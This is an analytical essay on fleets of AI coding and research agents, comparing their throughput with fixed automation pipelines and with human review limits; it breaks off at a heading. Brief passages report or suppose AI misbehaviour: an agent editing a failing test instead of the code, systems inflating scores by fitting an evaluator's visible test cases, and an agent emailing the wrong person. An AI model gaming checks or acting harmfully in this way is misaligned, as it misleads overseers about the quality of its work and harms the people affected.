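In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995, but nobody had written all of it in a form a computer could check. Dozens of agents wrote it in the language Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens and 13 million lines of code.

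The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of what they had already proved. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could then look up which unproved statements were ready to work on.

Two months later, 1,000 agents did the job again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and with no researcher directing them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains how they shared the work. One lead agent divided up the problem for 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database, which could handle a thousand agents writing at once. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. A grader checked each proof the agents submitted.

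There were still gates at each action, but no person staffed them. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

The second fleet was about nine times as fast as the first and had perhaps 20 times as many agents, if "dozens" means about 50. The two are hard to compare fairly because the second fleet started with 47 smaller results from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, and it probably had a better model. It used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million for Fable 5.2, those tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting input.

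Proofs are close to ideal work for an unattended fleet because Lean accepts or rejects each piece without a person, and one agent can safely build on another's accepted result. The main remaining risk is proving a slightly different theorem than intended. For the September proof, a program confirmed that the statement matched the intended theorem.

### When extra agents help

Demonstrations like these don't show what a single agent would have done with the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this in 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent.

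| Type of task | Change in success rate from using a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software issues | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% with separate agents, −19% with a coordinator |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In finance, the best team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, and in Minecraft the worst team reduced it from 57% to 17%. Financial questions often need several kinds of source, which agents can search at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each dependent on the one before. In one example, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third made the object, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

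Extra agents also tended to reduce success when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Most of the models passed that level on the software tasks. Coordination takes part of a team's fixed budget away from the work itself. This overhead was highest in teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, and the models date from 2025. The study also measures success rather than speed. A team that finished in half the time with 15% fewer successes would still raise throughput by 70%. But a developer with a list of separate tasks can run them in parallel without that loss by giving each one to a single agent. Teams make most sense when one large project has to finish sooner or is too big for one agent to keep track of.

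Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they treat as the efficient size. Total token use kept rising with team size, so eight agents used more tokens than one on the same application. The study's token counts don't measure software quality or completion time. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recommends three to five agents but gives no data for this.

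How agents exchange information probably matters more than any fixed ideal number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is 28 for eight agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If one of the thousand coordinates the rest, there are only 999 links, but the coordinator has to handle them all.

A shared store of notes avoids both problems if agents read only what they need. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested such a store with up to 128 agents running a small model, and results kept improving as the number of agents grew. Other designs improved less and less or got worse, which the paper attributes to agents reading without limit. With the shared store, no agent had to wait for any particular agent, so one that failed at every step did little harm to the rest.

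### Mistakes that every copy makes

Most fleets consist of many copies of the same model, so an error that one agent makes is likely to recur in the others. This matters most when agents check each other's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of faults, and c is the correlation between their misses. Then

share that both miss = p² + c × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. That rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Similarly, running more copies of METR's GPT-5 agent would not have helped on the tasks it always failed.

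Cursor tries to make its reviewers differ. Some see everything the worker did, while others see only the result or only the code. It has also used different models as reviewers. Lin suspects this did a lot to keep quality up, but gives no separate measurement of its effect.

Agents can also all depend on the same weak test. If it overlooks a fault, every agent may build on the faulty code, which makes later repairs larger. Osmani adds that agents sometimes write valid tests that miss the cases that matter. A single developer can rerun an otherwise good test that occasionally fails for no reason, but such a test can hold up forty agents at once.

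### One owner and a coordinating agent

A person can also work with a fleet through a coordinating agent. Oskar Groth, who runs the Mac software company Cindori alone, used to work with several agents directly, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember which agent was changing what. His *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026) describes the arrangement that replaced this.

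Each product or area, such as customer support, has a coordinating agent that does none of the work itself. It assigns each task to another agent, which has its own copy of the code and stays responsible until the task is done. A fresh agent reviews the result. Another agent oversees all the coordinators, follows up on stalled work and each morning sends Groth a single summary of what needs a decision.

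Cindori's projects received 5,001 commits in the two weeks starting at the end of September. One project, Backdrop, received more commits in those two weeks than in the previous five years. That comparison exaggerates the gain, because Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. A high commit count can also mean little, as Cursor's old fleet shows. The number of merged pull requests is more informative, but it doesn't show how many were useful or faulty.

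Groth can't have read most of them closely. Another product, Sensei, had 662 merged pull requests in five days, or about 132 a day. At four minutes each, reading them would take almost nine hours a day. Groth instead suggested ideas, answered the coordinators' questions and made decisions about taste, direction and money. Even so, Groth describes the owner as the bottleneck.

In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) reports spending 20 to 24 hours on an application that seven agents built in 78 hours under a head agent. If the 78 hours were consecutive, Zehentleitner spent six to seven hours a day on it, nearly a full working day.

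## Whether the throughput needs agents or only automation

A scheduled job can test a project every night, and a parameter sweep can run one simulation with a thousand different settings on a thousand processors. On an assembly line, each station repeats one operation, and a faulty item goes to a repair bench while the line keeps moving. Nobody approves each step, so these systems avoid the waiting that limits a gated agent. If a fleet of agents gets most of its output from running many copies through the night, much simpler automation might produce most of it.

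### Who chooses the next step

In automation, people fix the sequence of steps beforehand. In agency, the system chooses its next step from what it has found so far.

A language model can carry out every step of an automated sequence without making it agentic. Suppose a program sends a file to a model, runs the tests on the reply, and sends back any errors for another try. The model writes the code but never decides what happens next. An agent given the same file might read the code that the test covers, find that the test is wrong, and fix the test instead.

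Many systems fall between agents and automation. *FreeEvolve* (2026) describes a system at the agentic end, in which an agent improves programs, chooses every experiment and decides when to stop, with no outer loop. Airbnb's conversion of its test files, Google DeepMind's program search AlphaEvolve and Andrej Karpathy's experiment loop autoresearch leave fewer decisions to the model.

| System | What people fix beforehand | What the model chooses |
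|---|---|---|
| Nightly test run | Everything | Nothing |
| Airbnb's conversion | The steps, their order and the number of retries | The text of each new file |
| AlphaEvolve | The search method and the scoring | Each new candidate program |
| autoresearch | The score, the one file to edit and the time per experiment | What to try next and how to code it |
| *FreeEvolve* | The goal, the scoring and some general advice | Also how many experiments to run and when to stop |

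### Airbnb's test files

Airbnb had nearly 3,500 test files written for an old testing library, Enzyme, and wanted to move them to a newer one. Covey-Brandt, in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, describes the pipeline that each file went through:

1. A model rewrites the file for the new library.
2. The pipeline runs the tests. If any fail, it sends the model the errors and the latest version of the file, and tries again.
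3. It does the same with the style and type checks.
4. Once the file passes everything, the pipeline marks it complete.

Each step had a maximum number of attempts, and hundreds of files could go through at once. Most of the simpler files passed within ten attempts. For harder ones, the engineers added more context to the prompts, up to 50 related files. Choosing the right files helped more than perfecting the prompts' wording.

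The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours, or about 650 an hour. The engineers then took small samples of files that had failed in the same way, changed the prompts or scripts, and ran the pipeline again. Repeating this for four days raised the share to 97%. By then the pipeline had retried many of the difficult files 50 to 100 times, so the engineers spent another week finishing the last hundred or so by hand.

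Airbnb's whole test migration took six weeks, while doing it by hand was estimated to take a year and a half. That is about 13 times as fast, if the estimate was right. InfoQ's *How Airbnb Used LLMs to Accelerate Test Migration* (2025) attributes the result to the mix of workflow automation and language models.

The four-hour run took less than 2% of the six working weeks. The four days of tuning and the final week leave about four weeks, most of which presumably went on building the pipeline. Running twice as many files at once would have saved two hours. The engineers also did the agentic part themselves, looking at what had gone wrong and deciding what to try next.

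### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs instead of converting existing ones. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The user normally also supplies the evaluator, a program that scores each candidate (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

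From then on, the loop is fixed. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far, and a model writes altered versions of them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and only the best correct ones go back into the collection, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Rules written in advance determine which programs to build on and how to keep the collection varied.

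A system can make new discoveries without choosing its own sequence of steps. AlphaEvolve, which works this way, beat the previous records on about one in five of the more than 50 unsolved maths problems it tried, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Candidates are less independent than Airbnb's files, because each new one builds on earlier results. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how working on several candidates at once affected results on a signal-processing problem. Running four at once cut the running time by 74% and barely affected the final score. Running eight cut the time by 85%, but the score fell by 0.031, on a task where their system normally scored about 0.73. With eight running, more candidates start before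 the latest results are in.

People also have to work out what to score. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months refining their goals and finding hidden constraints before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions. The loop ran without them, but any measure of its throughput should include those months of preparation.

### An overnight experiment loop

Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch in early 2026 as a 630-line script. According to VentureBeat, the aim was to make the fastest possible research progress without any human involvement. A coding agent receives a program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score and tries something else. It may edit only one file and can't change the evaluation (techntrek, 2026). It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly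 100 a night.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, but the score filtered them out, so nobody had to read them.

Here a model does choose what to try next. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by giving the same task to ordinary tuning programs. These programs contain no language model and used earlier results to pick new values for a fixed list of 14 settings. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. The starting score was about 0.991, and lower is better.

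| Method | Average best score | Experiments per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restricted to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 289 |
| Agent free to edit the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 302 |
| Best ordinary tuning program | 0.9768 | 317 |
| Tuning program that Opus 4.6 could overrule in 30% of experiments | 0.9739 | 340 |

The best ordinary program and the best agent tied, because the gap between their results was far smaller than the variation from run to run. They also ran about the same number of experiments, because the five-minute limit set the pace. The agent's choices could affect only how useful each experiment was. The best result came from combining the two, so that the tuning program tracked what had worked and the model contributed its knowledge of how such models train.

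People had to set the ranges for the 14 settings, while the agent that edited code needed no such list. Leaving out the time the models spent deciding what to try also favours the agents in this comparison. But models stronger than Opus 4.6 now exist, and they might break the tie.

### When automation is enough

Automation works well when there are many similar items, because people build the pipeline once and use it on all of them. It also needs an automatic way to check the results. Otherwise someone has to read every one, and the pipeline can finish work no faster than that person reads.

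The actions an item might need must be known in advance, which also limits what can go wrong. A pipeline that can only rewrite a test file can't delete a database, so nobody has to approve its commands. Finally, the pipeline must be able to set a failed item aside for a person while the others continue.

Suppose 1,000 files each need a change that takes a developer half an hour by hand. The developer spends 20 hours building a pipeline that takes six minutes per file and handles 50 files at once, so it processes all 1,000 in two hours. The automatic check rejects 5% of them, and fixing those 50 by hand takes 25 hours. In each of the middle four rows of the table, one condition is missing.

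| Situation | Working hours needed | Files finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 47 | 21 |
| The files need 20 different pipelines | 427 | 2.3 |
| There is no automatic check, so the developer reads every result for 10 minutes | 214 | 4.7 |
| Another 30% of files need an action the pipeline can't take | 197 | 5.1 |
| Each file builds on the one before, so a failure stops the run | 145 | 6.9 |
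| The developer does everything by hand | 500 | 2 |

Losing any one condition cuts throughput by at least two thirds. Variety reduces it the most here, but that depends on how long a pipeline takes to build. In the fifth row, the run also can't continue far into the night, because after about two hours on average it reaches a file it can't convert.

A plan to run many coding agents on separate tasks can fail for the same reasons. The developer joshnroy proposes planning a batch of tasks, giving each to an agent, then reviewing and merging the results, which is a fixed sequence with an agent inside one step. joshnroy expects the gain to depend on how independent the tasks are, how easily a person can switch between them and how long planning takes. The developer guesses that someone who plans and reviews every change one at a time gains about 50% at most.

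The check also has to measure what people want. When Ai and colleagues let three systems read the evaluator's code, including its fixed test cases, the systems' scores rose by 0.093 on average, but the advantage was only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. Most of the apparent gain came from fitting the visible cases. The remedy was to keep the evaluator private, which works for both pipelines and agents.

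### The same tasks with and without an agent

Five studies compare fixed workflows with agents more directly:

- Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had a script and a browser agent download breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website.
- García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, turned an agent's successful runs on routine phone and music tasks into fixed workflows, then compared these with the agent.
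- Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built fixed workflows for 19 kinds of task, from tax rules to trip planning, and gave an agent the same tools.
- Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, asked both kinds of system to improve programs for planning problems. The fixed workflow was OpenEvolve, which works like AlphaEvolve, and the agent used the same model.
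- *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested repairs to broken research code, using one model in a fixed prompting workflow and in two coding agents.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports | 98.9% accurate, 16 seconds per patient, $0.030 per report | 96.5% accurate, 207 seconds, $0.187 |
| Routine app tasks | 30 of 30 solved, 0.6 seconds, $0.00002 each | 29 of 30 solved, 46 seconds, $0.0023 |
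| 19 kinds of task | Average score 0.64, $0.70 per 100 items | Average score 0.56, $1.66 per 100 items |
| Factory scheduling, distance from best known result | 0.91% | 1.08% |
| Shortest route through many cities, distance from best known result | 0.041% | 0.020% |
| Research code with the simplest errors | 53% repaired | About 82% and 96% repaired |

The fixed workflow was cheaper than the agent in all three studies that report costs. At the speeds measured in one study, a script would handle 224 patients an hour and an agent 17, so matching one script would take about 13 agents running in parallel. However, the website stayed stable during that study, and scripts are most likely to break when a page changes. The agent also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model.

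Kumar and colleagues' results varied a lot around the average. Fixed workflows were cheaper on all 19 kinds of task but more accurate on only 12. The agent was more accurate on the other seven, including customer service for a shop, where the next step depends on what the customer says. They also used an old model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a newer one might make fewer of the failed tool calls that hurt the agent's results.

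In Lv and colleagues' tests, which used recent models, the agent won on the routing problem. But changing only the original program's population size, from 300 to 100, gave 0.014%, better than any agent they tested. An ordinary parameter sweep could have found that change. On a third problem, cutting glass, the fixed workflow found no improvement, while the agent with the same model reduced waste from 5.34% to 5.30%.

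The agents' clearest advantage was in repairing research code. One error may come from a missing library and the next from a wrong file path, so it is hard to write out the right sequence of fixes in advance.

Ai and colleagues tested separately whether an agent should write the candidates and whether it should run the search. They kept the agent, the model and the number of candidates the same, and changed only whether fixed rules or the agent decided what to build on and when to change direction. On signal processing, the score was 0.760 with fixed rules and 0.639 when the agent decided. The agent's version also used 19% to 28% more tokens, partly because it kept rereading a growing history. In a broader comparison, their system cost $41 per run, while CORAL, in which four agents ran their own searches, cost $115.

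But writing the candidates sometimes did need an agent. One task was to improve a planning program with about 680,000 lines of code, far more than a model can read in one call, so the agent had to find the relevant code and choose which parts to change. Inside the fixed search, it improved the program's results by 13.2%, against 4.6% when it worked alone for as many rounds. Ai and colleagues were testing their own system, and most of these comparisons rest on three runs or fewer. Still, the results suggest that allowing agency only within certain steps can provide much of its benefit.

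### Varied work and the cost of a pipeline

Most developers don't have 3,500 similar files. Their task lists contain a login bug, a slow page and a request for a new button, each of which may come up only once. Building a pipeline for any of these would take longer than doing the task.

Suppose the developer in the 1,000-file example uses agents instead of a pipeline. Writing the instructions takes four hours, each file takes an agent half an hour, and 50 agents run at once. The check rejects 10% of the results, which the developer fixes by hand. The total is 64 hours, compared with 47 for the pipeline when the files are all alike. If the files need 20 different changes, the agents still take 64 hours as long as one set of instructions covers them all, while the pipelines take 427.

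Agents have become much better at varied work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 workplace tasks, at an average cost of 35.5 cents, up from 43% for the best agent in 2024. Fable 5 also did something harmful in 1.9% of cases (about 13 tasks), such as emailing the wrong person, which a pipeline that can't send email can't do. These errors are a reason to bring back approval gates.

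How often a task has to recur before a pipeline pays for itself is easy to calculate. If C is the cost of building the pipeline, a the cost of one agent run and r the cost of one pipeline run, then

runs needed = C / (a − r)

A pipeline that takes a developer one hour to build, at $100 an hour, pays for itself after about 282 runs if an agent run costs 35.5 cents and a pipeline run costs almost nothing. Few office tasks recur that often in exactly the same form.

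But the developer may not have to build the workflow. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave an agent the records of successful runs, and it wrote a fixed workflow in three to five minutes. Each workflow cost 6 to 13 cents, including the recorded runs, and paid for itself after 31 to 50 uses. A small model handled any steps that still needed judgment by answering narrow questions, such as which of the available music genres the user meant.

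When the agent had only one recorded run to learn from, two of the three workflows solved just 2 and 4 of their 10 test tasks, because the agent had treated details of that run as permanent. With three or more runs, all three workflows solved all 10. However, the test tasks repeated instructions the agent had already seen, with new data, so the study doesn't show how the workflows would handle new requests.

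Kumar and colleagues found something similar. On eight kinds of task, the best automatically written workflows scored 0.76 on average, against 0.55 for those built by hand. Some of the automatically written ones were ordinary code that solved the task without calling a model.

An organisation can use both agents and automation. Agents do a task the first few times, then write a pipeline for it if it keeps coming up. After that, they handle new tasks and any cases the pipeline rejects. Airbnb's engineers spent four days studying failures and changing prompts, and a current agent could probably have done much of that work. In the 1,000-file example, if agents cut the developer's time on each of the 20 pipelines to one hour, the total would fall from 427 hours to 47.

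### Drexler, Gwern and Bengio

People argued about whether powerful AI needs agency well before coding agents existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could supply very advanced abilities and even automate AI research. The essayist Gwern Branwen had taken the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern argued that people would prefer agents because they act without waiting for humans. Agents would also be better at thinking, Gwern argued, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how to tune themselves.

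Airbnb's pipeline and AlphaEvolve support Drexler on throughput. Both ran work in parallel without waiting for a person between steps, and neither let the model choose its next step. Gwern's first argument is therefore stronger against human approval steps than against automation. The evidence for his second argument is mixed. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues and by Ai and colleagues, fixed methods did as well as agents or better at choosing experiments and tuning settings. But using an agent was decisive in repairing research code and navigating a very large program. Drexler also leaves open who builds all the services. In these cases, engineers built them over weeks or, more recently, agents built them in minutes.

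*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) focuses more on safety than on throughput. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that could help researchers or judge whether an agent's planned action is too dangerous. AlphaEvolve gives some support to the idea that a system can speed up research without a model that acts freely. It is weak evidence for the rest of the proposal, because its fixed loop limits what an ordinary language model can do but doesn't change how the model was trained. The loop also favors higher scores whether or not the score measures the right thing.

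## Human work that remains after the agents finish

A pipeline or an unattended agent can finish a change without anyone's approval, but the change isn't useful until people start using it. Before that, someone usually has to review it, combine it with other changes and release the result. Removing approval steps during the work speeds up only that work, so the later steps then limit how soon the change becomes useful.

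Review used to keep pace with new code without much planning because, as Osmani points out, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Senior engineers can't read code faster than agents write it.

### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches and approves, much like gated agents. Autonomous agents take a task, work alone and return a pull request, like unattended agents.

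Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who never did. They used the non-adopter's figures from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters may be using AI tools privately. The non-adopter also had to have opened a pull request on the matching date. People tend to adopt a tool when they are already busy, so a less active match would have made the tool's effect look too large. The study then compared how much each developer's weekly output had changed from their own earlier average. For autonomous agents, it counted the agents' own commits and pull requests, which were zero before adoption.

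The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. The last column is the sum of the three generations.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
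| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added too. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The releases figure excludes autonomous agents, which can't issue releases, so the comparable gain in commits is 140%, nearly five times as large.

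Autonomous agents increased developers' output less than the word "autonomous" might suggest. Developers who already had supervised agents made about 14% more commits and 40% more pull requests by adding autonomous ones. These figures are for 2025 tools. The effect of Claude Code grew when a stronger model arrived that November, so current agents may add more.

### How far to trust these gains

The developers chose when to adopt a tool, so some of the gain may come from people who were about to become busier anyway. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Even if that whole rise reflected busier developers, most of the 109% gain from supervised agents would remain.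 But Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

The averages also give occasional programmers a lot of weight, because going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. For the most active quarter of developers, the three gains in commits add up to about 90%, half the overall figure.

The release figures come from a much smaller group, because most developers hadn't released anything in the weeks before adoption. Claude Code users released 29% more often, while the estimated changes for GitHub's supervised agent and Codex were close to zero.

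The study doesn't measure quality directly and excludes software that companies build for internal use, but it does examine whether people use the new software. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. By April 2026, the number had risen to about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations.

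### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. A reviewer who receives twice as many pull requests but has no more time can't approve twice as many with the same care.

Suppose agents multiply the work arriving at a stage by A, while the human effort there stays the same. The stage's output then grows by the factor

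output gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when 1% more work arrives. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra work can make up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is close to zero, the stage needs work and effort in fixed proportions, so more work without more effort adds almost nothing. If σ is 1 or more, output grows without limit as more work arrives.

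The study's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, θ is 0.5. As A grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero and leaves

output gain = 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26

So unlimited agent output raises the output of this one stage by about 26%. The table shows how much that figure depends on the two parameters.

| Work arriving from agents | σ = 0.25, θ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 |
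|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | +21% | +43% | +33% |
| Ten times as much | +26% | +59% | +82% |
| No limit | +26% | +59% | +100% |

In the first column, most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. In the last column, the formula matches Amdahl's law with half the work sequential.

The middle column shows the values that best fit the data. Extra lines of code have to pass through five more stages before release, and each stage reduces the gain. With the fitted values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so they probably help with later stages too, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

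Demirer and colleagues call the model "highly stylized", and 0.25 is a rough estimate. They fitted two parameters to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code, and assumed the same parameters for every stage. The formula also keeps human effort fixed at each stage, but developers who no longer write code can spend that time reviewing it, which would raise the limit.

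### How Anthropic moved the limit

An organisation can also raise the limit by automating the stage that causes it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic was already using teams of agents to review nearly every pull request. The share that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, but a person still decided whether to approve each pull request.

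By October, people's approval was no longer always necessary in the repository that holds Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, which Osmani co-wrote, describes what happens to a change:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change before anyone opens a pull request.
2. Automatic tests, a group of reviewing agents and a separate security review all examine the pull request. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks it.
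3. A classifier judges the risk and requires approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. The tests run again on the latest version of the project with the change included.
5. Anthropic's staff use the new version first. Other users get it gradually, and engineers can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

The aim is for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that people can read less of the code without raising the rate of visible faults, but it doesn't show that the total number of faults fell. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, engineers would still have reverted 20% more changes. Reverts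 also don't count faults that nobody has noticed.

Anthropic keeps most of its code in a separate, much larger repository. According to Anthropic (2026), people and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day there in May and over 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours, or the full eight-hour workday of 625 people.

Anthropic now says the bottleneck is the systems that store, build and test code. These systems copied code from the repository about 25 million times a day to run automated tests. Git couldn't comfortably handle that load, so seven engineers built a replacement called Scion, along with a new review tool, in five months. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that tests now get their copy of the code in seconds instead of minutes.

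### What a merged change leaves out

The increase from 2,500 to 30,000 merges a day is measured from May's average to a figure close to the peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Those figures are roughly seven and twelve times May's average.

The unit being counted also changed between late May and mid-July, as engineers moved from ordinary pull requests to the new review tool. If the new tool makes small changes easier to submit, part of the growth comes from splitting the same work into more pieces. Some merges may also repair earlier ones, and some add little. Anthropic's engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of Scion in response to hypothetical problems that reviewing agents had raised.

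These figures don't contradict the weak-link results, because merging comes well before release and use. A company could merge ten times as many changes and still give its customers only slightly more of what they want. Some of Anthropic's changes, such as Scion itself, have clear value, but the number of merges doesn't show how many do.

People also still seem to set much of the pace. Merges fall at weekends, which surprised Newman. They also fell from between 6,000 and 8,000 a day on weekdays earlier in July to below 1,000 a day late that month, during what the chart labels a "Quiet week". Neither drop should be so large if the agents found, did and merged most of the work without people.

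Automated review also doesn't do everything that human review did. Wang says code review has two purposes, finding faults and helping a team understand its own code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no human reviewer would do. It also reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. That may matter little while agents can explain and repair the code, but it may be a serious problem when they can't fix a fault.

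### Review backlogs elsewhere

Most organisations haven't automated review this far, and their reviewers may respond to the extra work by reading less closely. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of reviewers who were getting more AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer comments, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. This account is second-hand, and Buenahora works for Cortex, which sells software to engineering teams.

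One team saw a similar fall in comments and drew the opposite conclusion. Trellis (2026) reports that after it adopted AI coding tools, its output grew by 55% and its review comments by 19%, which is about 23% fewer comments per unit of output. Reviewers asked for about as many changes per pull request as before, so Trellis concludes that each unit of code became less of a burden to review. But reviewers who read less carefully would also leave fewer comments. Counting the faults found after merging would help distinguish a lighter burden from less careful review.

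It can also be hard to tell how much of the extra output comes from AI. Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, went from about 30 to 70 pull requests a day, but it hired engineers and moved people to new projects during the same period. Its records of AI use are incomplete too. One of its heaviest Claude Code users had no commits marked as written with AI, because the setting that adds the label was off.

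### Attention per accepted task

Gated and unattended agents both need human attention, but at different points. Suppose a task takes an agent two hours. A gated agent stops five times for a 4-minute answer, and the developer then spends 20 minutes reviewing the result, which is already partly familiar. An unattended agent never stops, but the developer spends 40 minutes reviewing its result. Both take 40 minutes of the developer's time per task. If the developer accepts 80% of the gated agent's results and 50% of the unattended agent's, as in the earlier example, the unattended agent needs more attention per accepted task.

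The last two rows of the table assume that reviewing agents repair or reject enough bad work to bring the accepted share to 80%, and that only one result in four then needs a 20-minute human review.

| Arrangement | Human minutes per task | Share accepted | Minutes per accepted task | Accepted tasks per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, a person reviews everything | 40 | 80% | 50 | 9.6 |
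| Unattended, a person reviews everything | 40 | 50% | 80 | 6 |
| Gated, mostly automated review | 25 | 80% | 31 | 15 |
| Unattended, mostly automated review | 5 | 80% | 6 | 77 |

When a person reviews everything, unattended agents produce less accepted work than gated ones, however many run. When review is mostly automated, they produce about five times as much as gated agents, because a person still has to spend 20 minutes answering the gated agents on every task. An organisation that removes the gates during the work but keeps full human review may gain nothing.

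When the developer runs out of time, gated agents stop, but unattended agents keep adding to the review queue. If a fleet finishes 20 changes a day and the developer can review 12, 160 changes will be waiting after four working weeks, and a new one will wait about 13 working days for review.

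## How much of the gain comes from task length, parallel running and hours

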